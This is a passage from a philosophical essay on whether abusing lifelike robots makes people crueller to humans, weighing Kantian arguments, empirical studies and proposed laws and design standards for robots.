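The philosopher Paula Sweeney, whom Flattery quotes, points out that we believe an animal's pain behaviour comes from pain, but not that a robot's does. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio similarly object that someone who smashes robots every day gets used to smashing things that feel nothing. This habit is different from ignoring real suffering, and it is not obvious why one should lead to the other.

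Robert Nozick raised the same problem about animals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why, if animals do not matter in themselves, killing them should make someone who clearly distinguishes them from people more likely to kill people. He also asked whether butchers commit more murders, and whether someone who enjoys hitting a baseball is more likely to hit a person's head. Many readers will reject Nozick's premise because they think animals do matter in themselves. Darling accepts the same premise about robots, so the question is harder for her than it was for Kant's followers.

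Flattery replies that our moral reactions don't depend much on what we believe. In 2015 Boston Dynamics published a video in which an employee kicks its robot dog, Spot, whose legs scramble to regain balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although nobody thought Spot could suffer. He argues that if we react to how a thing behaves, ignoring that reaction with robots could weaken it with people too.

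Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing robots with fictional characters. We pity or despise characters in films without believing they feel anything. A robot that struggles, tries to flee and turns to bystanders for help might move us more than any fictional character, and so encourage kindness or cruelty even in people who know it is a machine. Coghlan and his colleagues present this as a possibility and don't claim to have evidence for it.

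Both replies show that people can feel sympathy for something they don't believe is suffering. To succeed, they must also show that suppressing this sympathy has the same effect as suppressing sympathy for something people believe is suffering. An actor who strangles a colleague on stage every night presumably gets used to the gasps, but we don't expect him to walk past someone choking in a restaurant. Just as he has learned to ignore gasps only in a play, a person who hits robots may learn to ignore only robots, even if the sympathy they felt at first was real.

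The same gap appears in Flattery's answer to a principle he finds in Robert Sparrow's work on the rape of robots. The principle is that doing something to a robot makes a person more likely to do it to people only if the act represents doing it to people. Flattery answers that someone who smashes a robot may unconsciously represent a human victim, which would meet the principle's condition. Even if they don't, he argues, the studies suggest that they can have a moral reaction to the robot. But this second reply doesn't refute the principle, which is about what the person will later do to people.

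There is also evidence that people's beliefs affect how they act. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review pooling earlier experiments, found that people behave less generously and are less morally engaged with artificial agents than with humans in matched situations. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, describe an older study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky. Users insulted it far more often and more aggressively than people insult each other, and the researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. These users apparently had different standards for treating the machine and treating people, as Sweeney's objection would predict.

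However, the belief that robots feel nothing may not be fully stable. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, found that participants attributed a greater capacity for pain to a robot when someone harmed it than when nobody did. Most of them may still have thought the robot felt almost nothing. But if cruelty makes a robot seem more sentient, the person being cruel may not distinguish robots from people as clearly as Nozick's argument requires.

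### Evidence from animals and video games

Studies have repeatedly found that people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be violent towards people. This is why some US states have cross-reporting laws, under which officials who investigate cruelty to animals report suspected child abuse, or child-protection workers report suspected cruelty to animals. A correlation is enough to justify these laws, but the spillover claim requires that cruelty to animals causes the violence, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

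Arnold Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 people who had not. The abusers were more likely to have committed violent crimes, but also property, drug and public-order offences. Their cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before their violence than after it. This looks more like a general disposition to antisocial behaviour than like the progression from cruelty to animals to murder that Hogarth depicted in the story of Tom Nero.

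Flattery accepts that research has not established that abusing animals causes people to abuse other people, but says it has not ruled this out either. He allows that a lack of empathy may explain both kinds of abuse in some people, and suggests that continued cruelty to animals would probably entrench it. That is plausible, but it is the same spillover claim applied to people who are already callous, and it needs its own evidence.

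*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018), an analysis of public tweets, found a correlation for robots too. People who abused two robots on Twitter tended to be more antisocial in general. The paper suggests that these users may have had an aggressive character or been going through a difficult time, and does not treat the correlation as a sign that the robots made them worse. Abusing a robot might therefore be only a warning sign.

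Video games are the other common comparison, since players "kill" lifelike characters while knowing that nobody suffers. According to the American Psychological Association's 2020 resolution, which Flattery quotes, research has linked violent games to more aggressive behaviour and to decreases in "prosocial behavior, empathy, and moral engagement". The association also said there was not enough evidence to conclude that the games cause violence, as opposed to milder aggression such as shouting and pushing. Critics dispute even the link to aggression. Lima and Morisseau, citing the psychologist Christopher Ferguson among others, say that researchers have largely revised earlier claims about how games affect players' personalities and violent tendencies. Flattery also cites a 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson that found no link with aggression.

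Flattery makes two further points in defence of the claim that cruelty to robots spills over into cruelty to people. He argues that the lack of proof is not very surprising, because no ethics committee would approve a study of whether long-term game players assault people when they get the chance. He also considers the research on animals more relevant to robots than the research on games, because robots have bodies and people respond differently to a physical thing than to a character on a screen.

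But which comparison is better depends on the question in dispute, which is whether people's habits are shaped more by how a thing appears or by what they believe about it. If appearances matter more, a robot dog is more like a dog than like a character in a game, and the research on animals is the better guide. If beliefs matter more, the robot dog is more like the game character, because the person hitting it knows that it feels nothing. Flattery prefers the animal research because he assumes that appearances matter more, so he cannot use that research to show that they do. Even if he is right about appearances, the research has not established that cruelty to animals causes cruelty to people.

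### What carries over from machines to people

No experiment found as of late 2026 measures how people treat others after abusing a robot. Flattery knew of none in 2023, and Darling has acknowledged the gap. But several recent experiments with chatbots and simple programs come fairly close.

*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) comes closest to testing whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to people. Americans with supervisory jobs used ChatGPT to draft a company's public statement and to get advice on an ethical dilemma. They were randomly assigned to praise it, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. People in the blame group told ChatGPT that it should feel ashamed of its answers. All the participants then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a testing step before a product launch. Emails from the blame group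 averaged 2.08 for hostility, against 1.21 for the praise group, and expressed more disappointment.

This is some evidence that harshness towards a machine is practice rather than relief, since people who blamed ChatGPT were no gentler afterwards than people who praised it. But Bernays and colleagues report differences in the emails only between the blame and praise groups, and none between the blame and neutral groups, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. The participants were also following instructions, and had just spent several minutes criticising poor work when they received another piece of poor work to respond to. It is unknown whether the effect would last until the next day or extend to a real colleague.

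Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two much larger experiments, with 4,171 people in all. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers told some that their partner was a bot and others that it was a human, though it was always a program. Everyone then played with a real person. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating with that person were about a quarter lower among people who believed they had just played with a bot. (The drop was larger in the first experiment, but there the people who had played with a bot were also more suspicious that their next partner was not real.)

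Two of the results bear on the objection from belief. Participants whose first partner always betrayed them became less cooperative with the next person, and the effect was about as large for a known bot as for a supposed human. So an experience with a machine can affect how people treat others even when they know it is a machine. Participants also felt less empathy for a bot than for a human partner, and this partly explained why they cooperated less later. But the researchers measured empathy before the game began, so low empathy cannot have resulted from treating the bot badly, as Kant's argument would suggest. They also controlled for how participants had behaved towards their first partner. The effects on later cooperation therefore came from having a machine as a partner and from how that machine behaved, rather than from the participant's own cruelty.

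In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) found something similar with a chatbot. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing funny captions with GPT-4, which the researchers presented to half of them as a person called Alex. Afterwards, those who thought they had worked with an AI rated another person's caption roughly a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the others did. They had been more demanding towards the AI than the others were towards "Alex", but no less polite.

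These results are worrying, but they give Darling's proposal little support. Both sets of experiments compare dealing with a machine to dealing with a supposed human, whereas her proposal depends on the difference between treating a machine cruelly and treating it decently. If contact with machines itself makes people less considerate, banning cruelty to robots would not solve the problem.

Coghlan and colleagues think that young children may be most affected because their characters are still forming. The best evidence on children concerns manners. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington had a voice agent teach 22 children, aged five to ten, to say "bungo" when they wanted it to talk faster. Tynan (2021) reports that most of the children later tried the word on their parents, largely as a joke about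 acting like a robot. When an unfamiliar researcher spoke slowly, they rarely used the word and often waited patiently for her to finish. Hiniker told GeekWire that it is too simple to assume that everything children learn from a device will affect how they treat people.

The children in this small study apparently kept the two settings apart, even at an age when adults might expect them not to. However, a nonsense word from one afternoon is very different from years of kicking a robot pet. Some evidence also suggests a link in the other direction. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a study by Chernyak and Gary in which children who had a dog at home treated robot dogs better than other children did. Perhaps they had learned to be gentle from living with a dog, though families that keep dogs may differ in other ways.

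### Onlookers, and machines that seem to feel

Cruelty to a robot may also affect people who only watch. Gong (2025) reports that witnesses may imitate the abuse or feel empathy for the robot. A news article, *How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?*, warns managers that if abuse of robots looks normal, some customers may "generalize that permission toward human staff", though this is advice rather than a measured result.

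Imitation would differ from the process Kant described, because onlookers would be learning what others tolerate and need not have lost any sympathy. Lima and Morisseau make a related distinction about sexist insults to voice assistants. An insult in private is unlikely to reinforce a social norm, but other people who hear one may take it as a comment on real women, and as normal. If imitation is the main danger, what people do to robots in public matters much more than what owners do at home, where Darling's law would have most of its effect.

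Empathy seems the better response, and a supporter of Darling might want to encourage it by building robots that seem to feel more. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, give a reason to be careful. In five experiments, they led some participants to see a machine as socially and emotionally capable, then measured how participants thought about or treated other people. In one, participants watched the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour, then rated proposals such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. In another, participants read either that AI could really understand emotions or that it could not, then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card. In a third, they could give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff.

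| What Kim and McGill measured | Machine seemed more emotional | Machine seemed less emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Chose the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Gave the bonus to the staff fund | 37% | 50% |

Kim and McGill's explanation is that people who attribute a more humanlike mind to machines start to see machines and humans as similar. Since they still rate the machine well below a human, their view of humans drops. On a scale from 0 for an object to 100 for a fully developed human, participants who read about emotionally capable AI placed an average person at 78, while the others placed one at 83. Reading about an AI with only intellectual abilities, such as a program for medical diagnosis, did not have this effect. When the researchers added that Atlas, the dancing robot, had infrared and X-ray vision, the effect reversed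 and participants saw people as more human, presumably because these abilities made the robot clearly different from a person.

None of the participants abused a machine, and the effects came from a short video or text and may have faded quickly. Still, the findings complicate the case for encouraging empathy with robots. A robot that cries convincingly might discourage cruelty but also make people seem a little more like robots. Flattery could answer that feeling sympathy for a robot is different from crediting it with a mind, and that only crediting it with a mind caused harm in these studies. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, people who felt more empathy for their first partner cooperated more with the next. But a designer can hardly separate the two, because the crying and pleading that arouse sympathy also make a robot seem to have feelings.

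### How to test the claim

An experiment on whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to people could build on Wieringa's work. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes how she asked people to shake a robot violently. They felt guiltier when the robot cried or widened its eyes than when it did nothing.

Researchers could randomly assign people to shake a crying robot, shake an identical silent one, or stroke the crying one. Participants would repeat this over several weeks, since the claim is about regular behaviour. The comparison between the crying and silent robots matters most, because both groups perform the same violent movement but only one has to ignore signs of distress. Some days later, a different team with no visible connection to robots would measure how participants treat real people, for example by how much of a bonus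 they share with a stranger or how harshly they criticise someone's mistake. If Flattery's account is right, those who shake the crying robot should feel less guilt each week and end up treating people worse than the other groups do.

Testing whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to people would be expensive. If the effect were as small as the one Tey and colleagues found, researchers would need roughly 270 people in each group, more than 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and those people would have to keep coming back for weeks.

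The ethical problem is harder to solve with money. If the spillover claim is true, the experiment makes some participants crueller, and they may hurt strangers who never agreed to take part. An ethics committee would probably insist on adult participants, mild measures of unkindness and a short period of shaking the robot. These limits would exclude children, who may be most at risk, and a negative result after three weeks would be weak evidence about someone who beats a household robot for ten years.

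A safer design would try to reduce cruelty instead of causing it. Researchers could give robot pets to several hundred families and program half of the robots, chosen at random, to pull away and stop playing when someone handles them roughly. If that led to less rough handling, they could see whether the children in those homes also became gentler with their siblings and classmates. The study would not fully isolate the Kantian mechanism, because children might learn directly from the robot's response that hurting others ends the game.

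## What the law should do, and how Darling's view changed

When Darling published *The New Breed* in 2021, she no longer treated Kant's argument as simply carrying over from animals to robots. She still thought animals were the right comparison, and the book applies it to much more than cruelty. Shortly before the book came out, Selinger interviewed her about it in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (2021).

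Darling said that people have gained from animals because animals' skills differ from ours, so engineers might do better to build robots that complement workers than robots that replace them. She thinks holding a runaway robot responsible for harm would be as absurd as blaming a tiger that a zookeeper negligently let escape. Ancient clay tablets contain rules about an ox that wanders into the street and hurts someone. She also recalls that some psychologists once feared that Americans' attachment to their dogs would weaken their relationships with other people. She says they were wrong, and would rather people asked specific questions about robot pets, such as whether a company could use one to take advantage of her elderly uncle.

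Darling's account of the cruelty argument's history gives less support to the Kantian case. In the 1800s, she told Selinger, animal campaigners realised that the public's empathy for some animals was not enough to win them legal protection. So they began to argue that people who were allowed to be cruel to animals would be cruel to people too. She said they "didn't have a shred of evidence" for this. The argument caught on anyway, helped by class prejudice, because people accused the poor of beating their animals and saw them as a danger to everyone else.

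In the book, Darling gives the campaigners a little more credit. Henry Bergh, who founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, also worked to protect children, and around 1900 more than half of all organisations against animal cruelty did the same. A 2018 US law funds housing for the pets of domestic violence survivors, because abusive partners may hurt or kill pets left behind. But she adds that research is mixed on whether children who abuse animals become more violent.

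The campaigners against animal cruelty could have been right, even without evidence, that it affects how people treat each other. If they were wrong, laws against it would still prevent suffering, but a robot law that rested on the same claim would lose its justification.

### Darling's revised position

Darling writes in the book that she is "not satisfied with intuition" and wants rules "guided by evidence of whether and how robots can change our behavior". She says that if we knew abusing lifelike robots had a bad effect on people, we might start to regulate it much as we regulate animal abuse. But she also calls evidence-based policy on this question futile "in some ways". Research may never fully settle the question, and an answer may make no difference, because laws about robots "may follow our emotional intuition, regardless of what the academics think".

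She put this more firmly to Selinger, predicting that people would probably feel uncomfortable about violence towards some lifelike robots and pass laws to prevent it, just as they object to the abuse of some animals while happily eating hamburgers. Selinger asked whether such laws would be based on the arbitrary triggers that make one robot seem cute and another annoying. (Their example of an annoying one was Marty, a six-foot robot with googly eyes that looks for spills in Stop & Shop supermarkets and that shoppers hate.) "Yes, exactly," she answered, but added, "I'm not saying it's the best path," so her prediction was not a call for robot protection laws. She hoped that talking about robots would make people think harder about how they want to treat nonhumans generally.

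Darling's view did change, though less than it may seem. In 2012 she wrote that Kant's argument "logically extends" to robotic companions, and she offered public sentiment as a separate reason for protecting them. By 2021 she presented the first as an untested hypothesis and the second as a forecast. But she had called her 2012 analysis descriptive and had already admitted that sentiment is an inconsistent basis for law. She also kept her argument about children, and writes that she would stop her own child from kicking a robot dog in the park.

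Her forecast is plausible but far from certain. Most people at her own workshop thought a law would be ridiculous, even after they had refused to hit the dinosaurs. But the legal scholar Mamak cites a survey in which internet users mostly opposed rights for robots and AI but favoured protecting them from cruelty.

If she is right, the resulting laws might fit the Kantian argument surprisingly well. Sentiment is a poor guide to which animals need protection, because a cow can suffer as much as a horse. But Kant's argument, applied to robots, depends on whether the machine arouses sympathy that its abuser has to suppress. By that standard, a law that protected an appealing robot dog but not Marty would cover roughly the right robots.

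### The neighbour's dog and the dog in the park

Suppose someone hits a robot dog with a hammer, and it whimpers until it breaks. The dog might belong to a neighbour, or it might be the person's own, smashed in a public park or at home with the curtains drawn.

One answer is that property law is enough. It plainly covers the neighbour's dog, and a legislature needs no theory of human character to justify it. The whimpering makes no legal difference, because the neighbour has lost a possession either way. Flattery replies that, for anyone who accepts the Kantian argument, protecting property is the wrong reason to protect robots, and that property law leaves owners free to abuse their own. If hitting a whimpering robot hardens people, it presumably hardens them even when they own the robot.

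Mamak (2022), in *Should violence against robots be banned?*, proposes a law against violence toward lifelike robots in public. His draft reads: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." He models it on Polish law, which punishes people for indecent acts, swearing and drinking in public, although they may go naked, swear and drink at home. Mamak thinks these rules are meant to spare witnesses an unpleasant experience. Many people find violence against a lifelike robot unpleasant to watch, whatever they believe about its feelings, so he thinks consistency calls for a similar rule. The penalty would be a fine or a reprimand, with no criminal record. Accidents and artistic performances would be exempt.

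Mamak also improves on Darling's definition. She wanted to protect robots designed for social interaction, but a passer-by often can't tell what a robot is for. Anyone can see whether it resembles a person or an animal, so he uses appearance as the test. Under his test, a sophisticated robot that looked like a loaf of bread would get no protection, but the stick-insect robot that Darling's definition left out would probably be protected.

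The person in the park would thus pay a fine, and the person at home would not. Mamak says explicitly that private violence against robots should stay legal. In a later chapter, *Mistreatment of Robots*, he defends the public ban as "not for the sake of robots but for the sake of humans". Kant's defenders could say the same, but they have different humans in mind. Mamak wants to protect the people watching, so he doesn't need the spillover claim. But if that claim is true, his law would leave people free to harden themselves in private.

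Discomfort is a rather weak reason to fine people, however. Mamak concedes that spitting and screaming in public are also unpleasant and that most places allow them. He answers that violence against robots is a new problem, which will grow as robots become more common and more lifelike. That may be a reason to discuss it early, but it doesn't explain why a bystander's discomfort justifies a fine for hitting a robot and not for spitting or screaming. He also replies to people who think there are already too many offences that their objection would count equally against the ban on public indecency, but some of them will accept that it does.

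Some people also attack robots for political reasons. In Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses a young woman who kicked a robot dog called Stampy in the head. The Russian military reportedly uses the same model. Sparrow suggests that some hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy, because governments and companies increasingly use robots to spy on people and police them. *Robot vandalism* (2026), a conference paper on human-robot interaction, similarly argues that some of this destruction is political expression rather than malice. Mamak's examples include a drunk person in California who knocked over a security robot in 2019 and kicked it repeatedly. His draft exempts artists but not protesters. Lawmakers could exempt attacks on police and security robots, but appearance would then no longer be enough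 to decide a case, since a police robot dog can look just like a pet one.

### The dog at home

Only a law on Darling's 2012 model, which limits what owners may do to their own robots, would apply to an owner alone at home. The owner has consented and nobody is watching, so the only remaining reason for a ban is the act's effect on the owner and, through the owner, on other people. This is the purest case of the Kantian argument, and the one that depends most on evidence that does not yet exist.

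Enforcement would be awkward too. The police would usually learn of a smashed robot dog from a partner or child who had heard it whimpering. That person may need help more than the robot does, and a social worker could treat the report as a warning sign even if no law protected robots.

Sparrow offers a reason to condemn the person at home even if the act has no later effects. He recommends asking Aristotle's question, "What sort of person would do that?", and holds that cruelty to a robot can express attitudes that are wrong in themselves. His argument explains why many people would think less of a friend who spent an evening beating a whimpering toy. It gives much weaker support for a law, because people are generally free to have a bad character as long as they harm nobody.

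The Kantian reasoning might also ban too much. Flattery notes that if the law should stop whatever makes people more likely to treat others badly, it should presumably stop them from having more than a drink or two and from doing stressful jobs such as policing. He answers that only very lifelike robots are of much concern, and that Kant's argument about animals faces the same difficulty. He leaves open how much morality the law should enforce in general.

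The first part of this answer limits the number of robots the law would cover, but does not explain why the law should cover robots and not beer, when the evidence that drinking contributes to violence is much stronger. A better answer would compare what people would lose under each ban. Millions of people would hate to give up alcohol, and hardly anyone would miss the freedom to torment a robot dog, so a legislature might reasonably accept weaker evidence for the robot ban. It would still need some evidence, though, and would have to count the burdens on enforcement and research that Darling listed in 2012.

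### Whether anyone owes the dog anything

In a 2010 paper, which Flattery summarises, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be slaves, by which she means owned tools with no rights. She argues that this wrongs nobody because robots are not conscious. She worries that treating robots as similar to people dehumanises people and diverts care and resources that humans need. She grants that engineers might one day build a robot that suffers, but thinks they have a duty not to build anything to which its owner would have obligations. On her view, the person with the hammer wrongs the neighbour in the first case but does not wrong the dog in any of the cases.

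Darling doubts that "empathy is spent like video game coins", so that caring about robots leaves less care for humans. She points out that parents love a second child as much as the first, and cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino. With political ideology held constant, Americans who wanted the government to help with health care were more than 80 percent more likely to support animal rights than those who did not. This suggests that concern for people and concern for animals tend to go together. The study doesn't answer Bryson's point about resources, because a police officer who investigates a broken robot has less time for other cases, however much empathy the officer has. Bryson's worry about dehumanisation also gets some support from Kim and McGill's experiments, in which people who saw a machine as emotional came to see humans as slightly less human.

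But Bryson's position conflicts with the Kantian argument less than it seems to. The Kantian argument also assumes that people owe the robot nothing, and Flattery observes that Bryson does not consider this argument. A person could agree with Bryson that the dog is only a tool and still worry about its owner.

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh object from the opposite side. They doubt that moral status depends on inner properties such as sentience, which people define differently and cannot detect with certainty. They base it instead on the relationships between beings. Gunkel complains that Darling would protect robots only for our sake, which "instrumentalizes others". Coeckelbergh suspects that a reason for moral consideration should lie at least partly in the one who receives it. On this view, smashing the dog might wrong the dog itself, even at home, and whether it did could depend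 on what kind of companion the dog had been.

Flattery replies that the Kantian argument assumes that moral status requires sentience and that robots are not sentient. On those assumptions, a robot is not an "other" whom anyone could treat as a mere instrument. This shows that the argument is consistent, but it gives Gunkel and Coeckelbergh no reason to accept assumptions they reject, as Flattery more or less acknowledges. (He also lists a 2021 paper by Coeckelbergh among those that defend the indirect argument to some extent.) The relational view would also be difficult to turn into law, because the same model of robot dog may be a beloved companion in one house and a forgotten toy in the next. A court would have to find out which it was before deciding whether anyone had done wrong.

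### Building a dog that does not whimper

The robot dog whimpers when someone hits it with a hammer because an engineer designed it to. Flattery thinks this matters a great deal, because people can choose what kinds of robots to make, whereas Kant could not choose what dogs were like. A law protecting robots that seem sentient would protect the machines that create the risk to humans. Flattery defends the Kantian argument against most of its critics, but concludes that its supporters should prefer, where possible, to "minimize the appearance of sentience" in robots. This would reduce the risk more effectively than a ban on abuse, and would avoid a long public dispute about rights for machines.

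His principle goes further than one that Margaret Boden and colleagues proposed in 2017, which says that designers should not deceive vulnerable users and should make a robot's machine nature transparent. A see-through panel that shows the circuits would satisfy Boden's group but not Flattery, because he thinks a whimper triggers sympathy even in someone who can see the wires. He objects to features that trigger this reaction involuntarily, not to every machine that people grow fond of, since people have kept even rocks as pets.

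If manufacturers followed this principle, smashing the dog would be more like smashing a vacuum cleaner in all three cases. The neighbour could still claim compensation for the damage, and the Kantian would have much less to worry about.

The strongest reply is that some robots are useful because they seem alive. Darling told Selinger that robots can stand in for therapy animals where animals cannot go, and that some research suggests autistic children respond differently to a robot than to a therapist or another child. Flattery accepts that benefits like these can outweigh his principle. But then the most lifelike robots would end up with patients and children, and the question of protecting them would return on a smaller scale. One compromise would be to keep a robot's response to stroking and remove its response to pain, but without a whimper, a toddler may not know to stop.

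Recent rules for humanoid robots are closer to these design questions than to Darling's 2012 proposal. In August 2026, supervisors in San Mateo County, California, unanimously approved a resolution to regulate commercial humanoids, with requirements including permits and emergency kill switches, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026).

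On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a more ambitious plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid design, with public comments due between 3 and 9 December. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, report that a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on. It would also need a one-click control to turn off its emotional mode, and its makers could not design it to lure users into emotional dependence. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, adds that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard.

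The ministry aims to protect users from becoming too attached, which is closer to Boden's concern than to Flattery's. A robot could repeatedly remind its owner that it is a machine and still cry out when hit. The off switch would do more to address Flattery's concern, but the owner would control it, and someone who enjoys hearing a robot whimper could leave the emotional mode on. None of the requirements Zhou and Zhang list would stop an owner from hitting the robot, and since the standard is for humanoids, it would not apply to a robot dog.
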